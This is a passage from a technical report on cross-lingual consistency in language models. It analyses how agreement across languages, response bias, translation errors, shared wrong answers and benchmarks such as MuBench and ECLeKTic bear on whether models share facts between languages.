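0.70² + 0.30²/3 = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52

If the model were right on exactly the same questions in both languages and chose at random among the wrong options on the rest, agreement would be higher:

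0.70 + 0.30/3 = 0.80

The observed 68.4% is between the two, so item difficulty alone could account for it. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer in each language, one-third are hard, with a 20% chance, and the answers are otherwise independent. Accuracy would be 70.0% and agreement 68.7%, very close to GPT-4o's results. These figures could come from a model with a separate copy of every fact in each language or from one that shares every fact but sometimes misreads a question.

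The open models in the same comparison show a different problem. On MMLU they were right only 26% to 36% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, but their answers agreed on 47% to 59% of questions. Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 26.6% and an agreement of 52.8%, so about half of its matches, at least, must have been on wrong answers. (Its agreement was higher still on MultiNLI and GPQA, two other tests in MuBench.)

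Response bias is a likely cause of the agreement across languages. Han and colleagues took each open model's answer to be the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length. A model with no knowledge of the subject may still assign a higher probability to a familiar phrase or an option of a certain length, and translation usually preserves both. GPT-4o had to follow instructions and state its answer, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for the open models.

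Dividing agreement by accuracy does not correct for this. Han and colleagues use that ratio to compare language pairs within a single model, where it is reasonable. If it were used to compare models on MMLU, GPT-4o would score 0.98 and Gemma-3-1B would score 1.98, so Gemma-3-1B, which is close to guessing, would appear to share twice as much across languages.

### Newer closed models

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, tested four newer closed models on 433 four-option engineering questions, in the original Persian and in English. Two bilingual engineers prepared and checked the translations. Each model's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between the two languages, but each model answered between 14% and 20% of the questions correctly in only one language.

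The paper reports how many questions each model got right in only one language, so we can calculate the conditional probability and apply the accuracy correction. The second-to-last column of the table uses the actual number of questions each model got wrong in both languages, and assumes that the two wrong answers match for a third of them.

| Model | Accuracy, English / Persian | P(right in Persian, given English) | Agreement if answers were independent | Agreement if shared failures were random | Observed agreement |
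|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% / 79.2% | 90% | 65% | 77% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% / 78.3% | 91% | 63% | 77% | 82.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% / 70.4% | 85% | 54% | 68% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% / 71.4% | 88% | 54% | 69% | 74.8% |

These agreement figures are too high to be explained by item difficulty and random mistakes alone, unlike GPT-4o's result on MMLU. Each is about 6 points higher than those two factors would produce, and the extra matches are all on wrong answers. The models may share something between Persian and English that leads them to make the same mistakes in both languages, or some wrong options may be tempting in any language.

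The models' answers could also have matched across languages for several other reasons. The models could reason before answering, so they could have translated the Persian questions into English. The formulas were identical in both versions, and 171 questions came with a figure. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used the models through Perplexity, a commercial search service, and did not turn off web retrieval, so a model might have found the same page for both versions of a question. Many of the questions also require calculation, so the test covers more than recall of facts.

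They ran each version only once. A model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently in the same language, so some of the disagreement may not be caused by the change of language. For *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), researchers collected 32 answers per mathematical reasoning question in each language and found that answers within a language agreed more than answers across languages. Changing the language seems to add disagreement, but a study needs repeated answers to show how much.

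The best closed models can give nearly the same answers across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models to vote on policy proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and a Claude model did so on 93.8%. These votes are opinions, so the figures may not apply to facts.

Response bias can raise the rate of agreement across languages. In the same data, Grok gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes, but it voted yes only 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language. A model that voted yes at those rates without reading the proposals would give the same answer in all four languages on about 61% of them. GPT-5.4 voted yes almost half the time, so voting at its rates without reading the proposals would produce agreement on only about 13%.

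### Errors in translation and scoring

Faulty tests can also make a model look less consistent than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much training text.

Some translations changed the problem. The German version of a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts left out the "not". In another translation, an orange that cost 5 less than a watermelon became 5 times cheaper. The scoring program also misread correct answers, because it was written for English number formats and could read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Gemma-3-27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the program did not handle properly.

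Better number extraction raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Together, these corrections reduced the gap with English from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions. They also raised Gemma's Bengali score from 45.2% to 91.2%. The models had not changed, so errors in the test caused almost all of the apparent language gap.

Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini retranslate them, and checked whether models could now solve them. This process would catch translation errors, but it may also have simplified some correct questions that were hard to understand in one language. It could also miss errors that didn't prevent models from solving the question. For example, most models solved a German question that had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday".

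An error in the English original raises agreement across languages, because every translation repeats it. One MGSM problem about two salaries misstated the relationship between them, so correct arithmetic led to an answer that did not match the key. A model that solved the problem as written in every language would give the same number each time and be marked wrong. Researchers who counted identical wrong answers might mistake this for evidence of a shared misconception.

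In MuBench, GPT-4o translated the questions and was then tested on them. It also translated its translations back into English and scored how well the meaning was preserved. This could favor it over other models, because it would tend to choose wording it handles well, and the filtering would remove questions it could not translate reliably. If GPT-4o misunderstood an English term, its translation might preserve the misunderstanding and lead to the same mistake in both languages.

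Han and colleagues had people check 2,000 translated questions in each of 15 languages. Most of the average scores for meaning were above 4.7 out of 5, but Chinese averaged 4.4 and Japanese 4.1. This suggests the translations are generally good in the languages covered, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o does better on its own translations than on someone else's. Testing GPT-4o on independent human translations of the same questions would show that directly.

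### Consistency as evidence of sharing

Despite these problems, there is good reason to think that some agreement comes from shared representations. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could translate the names in each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". Models gave more consistent answers in language pairs where they translated names better, with correlations above 0.7 for the subject of the fact. When a model could not translate either name in either direction, its answers in the two languages were both correct less than 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that models map names from different languages to the same internal concepts, and that recall becomes inconsistent when this mapping fails.

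They also added the English name of the subject to questions in other languages. This raised the overlap of correct answers from 0.51 to 0.60 in Gemma-3-1B, and from 0.39 to 0.55 in OLMo-2-13B, a model trained mainly on English. The added name gave the models no new information about the fact, so it should not have helped if each language had a completely isolated copy of every fact. In 2023, Qi and colleagues edited a few facts into BLOOM in English and found that they spread mainly to languages with high RankC scores, which is another hint that the copies are not completely isolated.

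The correlation with name translation is weaker evidence of shared facts than the improvement from putting English names in the prompt. A model trained on a lot of Chinese text would learn both Chinese names and Chinese copies of facts, so it would translate well and answer consistently without sharing facts across languages. Answering correctly and translating the answer also both require the model to produce the name. The improvement from English names is harder to explain with separate copies, but it shows only that the model can reach a fact through English when given an English word. A model that used English as a pivot would show the same improvement, and the model may use another route when the question is entirely in Japanese.

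An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how storing separate copies of facts in each language could make a model more consistent. They trained small models on English and Chinese text, replacing some of it with English passages and their Chinese translations. Accuracy and consistency both improved, mostly because the models did better in Chinese. The researchers attribute this to transfer from English, but the models could also have learned separate Chinese copies of the facts from the translations.

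Training can also increase consistency directly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this in three open models. The most reliable method trains a model to rank the same candidate answers in the same order in every language, without using the correct answers. Training this way on all the languages together raised RankC on a multilingual version of MMLU by 9 to 12 points but accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points, so most of the gain in consistency did not come from answering more questions correctly.

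The same method was more successful on the BMLAMA facts. On facts that were not in the training questions, RankC rose by 13 to 20 points and accuracy by almost as much. Because the training supplied no correct answers, the models may have learned to recall facts in other languages that they could previously recall only in English. They may also have learned which kinds of answer suit which questions, which helps when the answer comes from a fixed list of candidates. Improvements from one set of questions carried over poorly to another unless the answer formats were similar.

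von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *PolyFact*, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that improved consistency most did not carry over to questions where the model had to write the answer itself. If the training had made the facts themselves available in every language, the form of the answer should have mattered less.

Researchers can control for question difficulty more easily when they can change a model's training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training a model after removing all Persian text about the people and things in its test. The model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian when it knew the fact in English, but only 24.4% when it did not, which was about the level estimated for a model without the knowledge. The original English model did not show this gap, so the facts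 known in English were not simply easier. Some knowledge had transferred from English to Persian, though most had not. Outsiders cannot remove text from a closed model's training data, so they have to look for questions on which separate copies for each language would be unlikely to agree.

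## Identical wrong answers across languages

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 in both French and Chinese, it may have learned the correct year separately from texts in each language. If it answers 1652 in both, any separate French and Chinese copies of the fact would have to contain the same mistake.

Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence of shared concepts when there are more wrong answers to choose from. Suppose a model with shared concepts repeats its mistakes in a second language 90% of the time (an invented figure). A model with separate copies that made random mistakes would repeat a third of them on questions with four options, and a ninth on questions with ten. The likelihood ratios are 2.7 and 8.1, compared with about 1.1 for the matching right answers about capital cities in the earlier example. These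 ratios assume that models with separate copies make random mistakes, which usually isn't true.

### Response bias in MuBench

Han and colleagues write that giving similar responses across languages, "even when incorrect", signals shared representations. This explanation can't account for one result in their own table. In MultiNLI, one of the tests in MuBench, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma-3-1B was right 32.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, yet its answers in two languages agreed on 86.2% of questions on average.

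The model was right in both languages on at most 32.7% of questions, so it gave the same wrong answer in both on at least 53.5%. Response bias is the likely reason. A model that chose one label 93% of the time regardless of the sentences, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would give the same answer in both languages on about 87% of questions. It would also be right about a third of the time, since the three labels are roughly equally common.

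The larger Gemma-3 models support this explanation:

| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Agreement across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 32.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.1% | 77.4% |

The smallest model's answers agreed across languages more than the largest model's, and about twice as much as those of the two models in between. It is much more likely that the smallest model defaulted to one label than that it shared more representations across languages.

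GPQA, a set of 448 very difficult science questions, also produced an odd result. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model from Alibaba, gave the same answer across languages on 64.0% of questions, compared with 47.5% for GPT-4o. As on MMLU, Han and colleagues scored the models differently, using GPT-4o's stated answer but Qwen3's most probable option.

Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's correct answers overlap less across languages. The scoring method seems a better explanation for GPT-4o's lower agreement, because every open model in the table had higher agreement on GPQA. Many GPQA options are numbers, formulas or chemical names, which change little in translation, so the most probable option could easily be the same in every language.

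Shuffling the options doesn't remove this kind of bias. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages. He asked each one 1,200 times, with the three answers in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly favored certain answers when Bradley also removed the question and asked it only to pick an answer from the list. The content of an answer mattered much more than its position. Researchers can check for this bias by showing a model only the options, in each language, and counting how often it picks the same one.

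### A corrected measure

Overall agreement mixes right answers with wrong ones, so a test of shared errors has to separate them and then allow for other reasons why errors might match. This takes four steps:

1. Keep only the questions that the model gets wrong in both languages.
2. Find the share of these on which it gives the same wrong answer. This is the wrong-answer agreement.
3. Subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is 1/(k − 1) for a question with k options, or one third with four options.
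4. Find how often two different models choose the same wrong option in one language when both are wrong. Subtract chance from this figure too, then subtract the result from the figure in step 3.

Chance agreement cancels out in the last step, so the final figure is the difference between the two agreement rates. Step 3 is still worth doing, because a model's matching errors need no further explanation if they are no more common than chance would produce.

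The fourth step matters because separately trained models often make the same mistakes. Bradley compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which many questions have ten options. For each pair of models, he took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Every pair matched more often than chance, by about 3 standard deviations for the least similar pair and 13 for the median pair.

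Those figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect. The median pair shared about 4,600 wrongly answered questions. With that many questions and ten options for each, 13 standard deviations would mean giving the same wrong answer on about 17% of them, compared with 11% by chance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 349 models on questions with up to ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Because the rate varies so much between tests, researchers should measure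 it on their own questions.

To see how the correction works, suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions in French and Chinese. It gets 200 wrong in both languages and chooses the same wrong option on 150 of them. Another model of similar accuracy answers the French questions. The two models are both wrong on 180 and choose the same wrong option on 108. (All of these counts are invented.)

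| | Same model, two languages | Two models, French only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 200 | 180 |
| Same wrong option | 150 | 108 |
| Wrong-answer agreement | 75% | 60% |
| Above chance (33%) | 42 points | 27 points |

The corrected figure is 42 − 27 = 15 points, equivalent to about 30 of the 200 shared errors. With so few questions, the sampling error is roughly 9 points either way, so the initial 75% agreement falls to between 6 and 24 points after correction.

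The result also depends on which models are compared. Kim and colleagues found two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed, because Meta built one from the other's language model. A Google model and a Writer model matched on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to give the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The comparison models should therefore come from several unrelated developers and be about as accurate as the model under test.

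Even with well-chosen comparison models, the corrected figure will be too high if the model has a bias that the others lack, such as Gemma-3-1B's tendency to choose one label. It will be too low if every model in the comparison has a language-independent representation of the same misconception, because the correction then removes a real effect of sharing.

### Errors from the text and from the test

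Shared training text can give models the same errors without any shared internals. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families the same questions about 300 writing systems. The models attributed features to scripts too often or too rarely in nearly the same pattern. For wrongly attributed features, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.86 to 0.95. The paper links this to the web text that all four families train on. In the same way, a single model could learn separate French and Chinese copies of a fact with the same error, particularly if one source page is a machine translation of the other.

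A model could learn a popular misconception separately in each language. For example, people repeat in many languages that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. MuBench includes a translated version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that target false beliefs of this kind. Matching wrong answers to these questions are therefore weak evidence of shared concepts. Giving the same wrong birth year in two languages would be better evidence if that year appeared on no web page, because the model could not have copied it from two different texts.

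Some answers are marked wrong only because the answer key is faulty. All 37 models in Bradley's comparison were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley notes that most questions on the test have a correct key, but the faulty ones are concentrated among the errors that nearly every model shares. Researchers should check these shared errors by hand before counting them.

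Ambiguous questions can also produce identical wrong answers across languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) tested models on classifying humanitarian texts and looked for cases where every commercial model gave the same wrong label in all seven prompt languages. It found 10 such cases (1.0%) in one set of results and 29 (2.9%) in another, and describes them as ambiguous edge cases. When models from different companies give the same wrong label in every language, the text or its label is a more natural explanation than anything inside one model.

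Translation errors usually make a model's answers differ between languages, as in the school mathematics problems that Peter and colleagues corrected. In one, the English version says every second glass costs 60% of the full price, while the German version says each additional glass costs 60%, so a model that solved both versions correctly would give two different answers.

### True and false statements

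True-or-false tests can't measure wrong-answer agreement. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Five models judged the statements true or false in eight languages. Two wrong judgments of the same statement always match, so wrong-answer agreement is 100% whether or not the model shares anything between languages, and the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Park and colleagues therefore compared which statements a model judged correctly in each language.

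Their results show how much response bias can vary between languages. In Korean, LLaMA-3.1-8B accepted 88% of the true statements, compared with 80% in English, but it also accepted 70% to 75% of the false ones. The gap between its acceptance of true and false statements was only 13 to 18 percentage points in Korean, compared with 47 to 57 in English. Its high score on true statements in Korean therefore came largely from a tendency to answer "true".

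A model that tends to accept false statements will make identical errors in two languages even when nothing else connects them. When Park and colleagues replaced the subject of each statement with a random one, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrongly accepted 75% of the statements in Korean and 76% in Japanese. If its mistakes in the two languages were independent, it would still wrongly accept 57% of the statements in both.

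Qwen3-14B had the opposite tendency and accepted only 22% of the true statements in Korean. Park and colleagues conclude that a bias toward "false" explains the Qwen3 models' apparent consistency in rejecting false statements better than real stability across languages does. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only closed model in the study, had no comparable collapse in Korean or Japanese, but it had also written the test statements, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

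### Where the errors arise

A wrong answer in Chinese may come from misreading the question, not knowing the fact or faulty reasoning. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, classified by hand the errors that a large open Qwen3 reasoning model made in 11 languages. On translated competition mathematics, most errors were in logic or calculation, and none of those in French, Russian or Thai came from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, most errors were factual, including over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese.

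This appears to conflict with Saji and colleagues' finding that translation errors caused most of one model's wrong answers in languages with little training text. The two studies used different models, languages and tests, and a stronger model may misread fewer questions. If misreading is rare, it interferes less with comparing wrong answers across languages.

But Skorobogat and colleagues also found that the models nearly always wrote their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. A model that translates questions into English in its written reasoning could therefore give identical wrong answers across languages without any shared features. Their analysis doesn't show how often this happens, because it sorts errors by cause and does not match them across languages. Errors on INCLUDE couldn't be matched this way, since its questions differ from one language to another.

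### Tests on closed models

*FirmCORE* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest to a direct test of hosted models. It gave 17 models descriptions of 2,805 pairs of firms, in Chinese and in English translation. The models had to judge whether each pair had an opportunity to collaborate and, if so, its strength, which of five types it was and which firm would provide the resources. This allows 31 answers, so random errors should match across languages only about 3% of the time. The researchers also turned off the reasoning modes, which makes written translation an unlikely explanation for matching errors.

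Their counts of identical and different wrong answers give the wrong-answer agreement for six models:

| Model | Wrong in both languages | Same wrong answer | Wrong-answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max | 34.8% of pairs | 25.0% of pairs | 72% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 39.9% | 26.2% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.1% | 21.5% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 50.0% | 26.1% | 52% |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.1% | 38.8% | 47% |
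| Llama3.2-3B | 91.5% | 6.3% | 7% |

Response bias again makes the high figures weaker evidence. When a pair had no opportunity to collaborate, the 17 models still answered yes 68% of the time in Chinese, and they tended to give supply as the default type. A model that gave the same answer in 80% of its errors would match itself across languages by chance on at least 64% of them, which is close to the figures for the three Qwen models. Different models also wrongly identified opportunities in the same pairs. Three or more models made this error on 97% of the pairs where at least one did.

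Random variation also affects the comparison. To test whether the order of the firms mattered, Du and colleagues reran nine of the models on the Chinese descriptions, reversing the order for 427 pairs. Their totals imply that Kimi-K2.7 changed its answer on about 39% of the pairs whose order stayed the same, and Qwen3.6-Max on about 5.5%. Much of the difference between Kimi's Chinese and English answers may therefore be unrelated to language.

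FirmCORE's prompts supply all the relevant text and instruct the models to use nothing else, so the benchmark tests judgment rather than recall. The Iranian doctoral exam questions draw on a model's own knowledge. A rough calculation from the published totals puts wrong-answer agreement between Persian and English at just over 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 80% for GPT-5. Claude's figure is about the same as the 60% that Kim and colleagues found between different models on other four-option questions. GPT-5's is higher, but it rests on only about 55 questions, and more accurate models tend to share more errors. The earlier reservations about translation and web retrieval in this test also apply.

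Free-form questions would be a better test, because a model that has to supply a name or a year has far more ways to be wrong. A limited search found no study that asks closed models free-form factual questions in several languages and reports how often their wrong answers match. Such a study would still have to account for tempting mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, and decide whether answers in different scripts mean the same thing. Researchers often use another language model for such scoring, but Kim and colleagues found that a model judge marks wrong answers correct when they match its own. Errors common to many models would then drop out of the sample, so people who read both languages would need to check the scoring.

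## Facts documented in only one language

Outsiders rarely know which languages a fact appears in within a closed model's training text. When the model gives the same answer in two languages, they therefore can't rule out that it learned the fact separately in each. A fact that appears in only one language of the training text would avoid this problem. For example, if a model learned a fact only from Hindi text and then answers correctly in Hebrew, it can't have learned the fact separately in Hebrew.

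People write about many local subjects in only one language, so researchers can use a natural experiment instead of creating facts. They can look for facts that probably appeared in a model's training text in only one language and ask the model about them in others. This can rule out separate copies of a fact in each language only if the researchers are right about the training text.

### A test based on Wikipedia coverage

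*ECLeKTic*, a benchmark from Google, uses Wikipedia to find these facts. Its developers searched the July 2023 editions in 12 languages: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Indonesian, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mandarin Chinese. In each language they sampled 100 articles that had at least 200 characters, at least 100 views that year and no equivalent in the other 11 languages. One example is the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

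Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Native speakers then discarded questions that made no sense without the article, and questions about science or other general knowledge. They also added context for foreign readers, so a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" specified the Israeli version. A second group of annotators corrected machine translations of the remaining questions into the other 11 languages. The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages. Of these questions, 64 were originally in Hindi and only 16 in German.

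Models have to answer from memory, without the article or a web search. Gemini 2.0 Flash marks the answers, using the translated article text as a reference. The benchmark's transfer score is the conditional probability used earlier, applied to the source and target languages. Its main score is overall success:

overall success = answers right in both the source and target language / all answers

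Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 Hindi questions correctly in Hindi, and 30 of those 50 correctly in Hebrew. Its overall success is 30% and its transfer score is 60%. A model that knows few facts can get a high transfer score if it can give those facts in every language.

### Scores for closed and open models

The first eight rows of the table come from *ECLeKTic*. The last five come from *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which uses "transfer score" to mean overall success. A ≈ marks a figure calculated from the other two columns.

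| Model | Right in source language | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | ≈ 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | ≈ 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ≈ 56% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ≈ 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ≈ 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | ≈ 18% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ≈ 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | ≈ 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
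| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 51.3% | ≈ 76% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 50.9% | ≈ 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 40.2% | ≈ 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 29.0% | ≈ 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 23.7% | ≈ 53% |

The closed models in the original test answered more than twice as many questions correctly in the source language as the small open ones, and a larger share of that knowledge transferred to other languages. The original transfer scores are probably a little too high because they seem to include the source-language version of each question, which counts as transferred by definition. With 12 languages, a model with no transfer would still score 8.3%. Leaving these versions out would reduce Gemini 2.0 Pro's score from 65% to about 62%, and Olmo 2 7B's from 17% to about 10%.

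When Google announced *ECLeKTic* in April 2025, it also reported a transfer score of 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 points above Gemini 2.0 Pro. The newer model answered only slightly more questions correctly in their source language (about 68%, compared with 64%), so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and Bajpai and colleagues found that reasoning improved transfer in Gemini's Flash models, including on this benchmark. They did not see the models translate whole questions into English, but the reasoning was usually 15% to 20% longer when the question was not in its source language. Some of the improvement may therefore come from translation in the written reasoning.

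The newest evaluation found for this report, by Bajpai and colleagues in June 2026, covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. On two tests of reasoning, many of the newer models lost less accuracy between languages than older models with similar accuracy in the source language. The researchers found no such improvement on *ECLeKTic* and describe progress there as stalled.

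Model size has a similarly limited effect. The benchmark's developers tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. Overall success kept rising, mostly because the larger models knew more facts in the source language. On the same benchmark, Bajpai and colleagues found that their accuracy-adjusted score leveled off as Gemma-3 models got larger. Anthropic's finding that a larger model shares more features fits the rise among small models better than the plateau among large ones, though Anthropic has not said how big the two models it compared are.

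### Whether other languages covered the facts

*ECLeKTic* assumes that every model trained on the source article, probably several times, and on other text about its subject in the same language. It also assumes that if Wikipedia in another language has no article on the subject, text about it in that language is rare or absent. Its developers acknowledge in the announcement that models may have learned the facts elsewhere, and that they use Wikipedia as a proxy because they can't inspect every model's training data.

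Some of the questions clearly don't meet the second assumption. Piratla and colleagues reproduce one that asks when the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi was established. It is one of India's best-known universities, and plenty has been written about it in English. Another, from an English article, asks who the protagonist of the Prizzi novels is. Jack Nicholson played him in the 1985 film *Prizzi's Honor*, which critics reviewed in many languages. Bajpai and colleagues quote a German question that asks which country AFN Bremerhaven was in, which a model can answer if it knows that Bremerhaven is a German city. These examples don't show how common the problem is among the 384 questions.

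In the published scores, GPT-5 answered 58.6% of the questions correctly in languages other than the source, and 50.9% correctly in both the source language and another. It therefore missed 7.7% of the questions in the source language but got them right in another. These were about 22% of all the questions it missed in the source language, which is surprising if the facts could be learned only from text in that language. Lucky guesses or random variation between attempts could explain some of these answers, and text in other languages could explain others.

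Text in the target language also doesn't seem to explain most of the correct answers. For each question, Piratla and colleagues counted how many of six languages mentioned the main name on the web, and found little relationship between this count and the number of those languages in which the model answered correctly. For example, one Hindi question asks which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a hill in India. The name appeared only in Hindi, English and Korean, but the model answered correctly in almost every language. It may not have learned the fact from Hindi alone, since the name also appeared in English, but the correct answers in languages with no mention of the name still look like transfer. However, the web isn't the same as a model's training data, and a page can mention Pavagadh without stating the fact.

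The developers' own check is less informative. They made a second set of 964 questions from popular articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias, and asked each question only in its source language and the languages without an article. The four closed models' transfer scores ranged from 56.8% to 67.8%, about the same as before. The developers see this as support for their assumption, but popular subjects are more likely to appear on other websites, so both sets could contain facts that the models learned in several languages.

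Undetected copies of the facts in the target language can make this test much weaker, as some hypothetical numbers show. Suppose a model with shared concepts has a 60% chance of answering a one-language fact correctly in another language, and a model with separate concepts for each language has a 5% chance of guessing it. One correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of shared concepts. If 30% of the facts also appear in the target language, and both models always recall those, the probabilities become 72% and 33.5%, and the ratio falls to about 2.

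Separate copies of facts in each language could explain any single answer more easily than the high transfer rates. To produce GPT-5's transfer score of about 79% this way, the model would need copies in the target language of more than three-quarters of the facts it knew. That seems unlikely for obscure articles in Hindi or Indonesian if the copies had to come from ordinary web pages. The model could easily have that many copies if its developer had machine-translated the training text, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiments. Developers of closed models don't usually disclose such translation in enough detail to check individual facts, so no selection of Wikipedia articles can settle whether the model relied on separate copies.

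### Why known facts fail to transfer

Hints recovered some of the facts that had failed to transfer. *ECLeKTic* reports that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language had the relevant information raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the title of the source article, in the original language, raised it to 75.8%. With the article text itself, the score was 96.0%, so the model could read the source language and answer in the target language, and its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

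Names seem to cause much of this difficulty. When Piratla and colleagues kept names in their source-language form in the translated questions, the drop in accuracy for Gemini 2.0 models shrank by 60% to 70%. Transfer is also better between languages that share a script. Across 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues found an average adjusted score of 79.1 for these languages and 61.7 for languages with different scripts. The two reasoning tests, which depend less on recalling names, showed little or no such gap.

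Shared spelling therefore helps, but it doesn't account for the 61.7. Results for individual language pairs vary too much for firm conclusions. Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly answered in Indonesian every question it had answered correctly in German, which uses the same alphabet, but the German result comes from at most 16 questions. From Portuguese to Japanese, the rate was only 23.5%.

Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the remaining errors come from uncertainty. They asked models each question ten times per language. One question was when Kreeda Bharati, an Indian sports organization, was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers varied but centered on roughly the right date. The researchers say the guesses should range over many centuries if the fact were inaccessible outside Hindi.

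On about 90% of the benchmark's questions, the average answer in other languages was close enough to the average source-language answer to count as equivalent. This suggests that scoring one attempt per question underestimates how much of the knowledge is available in those other languages. But a model that knew only that Kreeda Bharati was a modern Indian organization would guess a year in the late twentieth century. The average of such guesses could be close to the right date even if the model had never learned it.

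### Removing facts from Persian training text

Researchers who train their own models can check what the training text contained. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes a small model (572 million parameters) trained on about 187 billion tokens of English. The researchers then continued training it on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to preserve what it had already learned. They made several versions of the Persian text, each with different sentences removed.

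The test covered 500 facts of 20 types, such as a person's place of death or a country's capital. For each fact, the model chose between the correct answer and four similar wrong ones. A question about where an Iranian person was born, for example, offered other Iranian cities, so recognizing the name as Iranian was not enough. A native speaker wrote the Persian test sentences to avoid translation errors.

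| Training | Persian accuracy, all facts | When right in English | When wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Persian only | 35.0% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Same, without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Same, without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
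| Same, without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The important row is the one for the model that never saw the subjects' names in Persian. It answered 258 of the 500 facts correctly in English, and it also chose the right Persian answer for 103 of those 258, a transfer score of 39.9%. On the 242 facts it got wrong in English, its Persian accuracy was 24.4%, which the researchers call the non-transfer score. The model had no English knowledge of those facts to transfer, so the non-transfer score measures how often it succeeded by guessing or using other cues.

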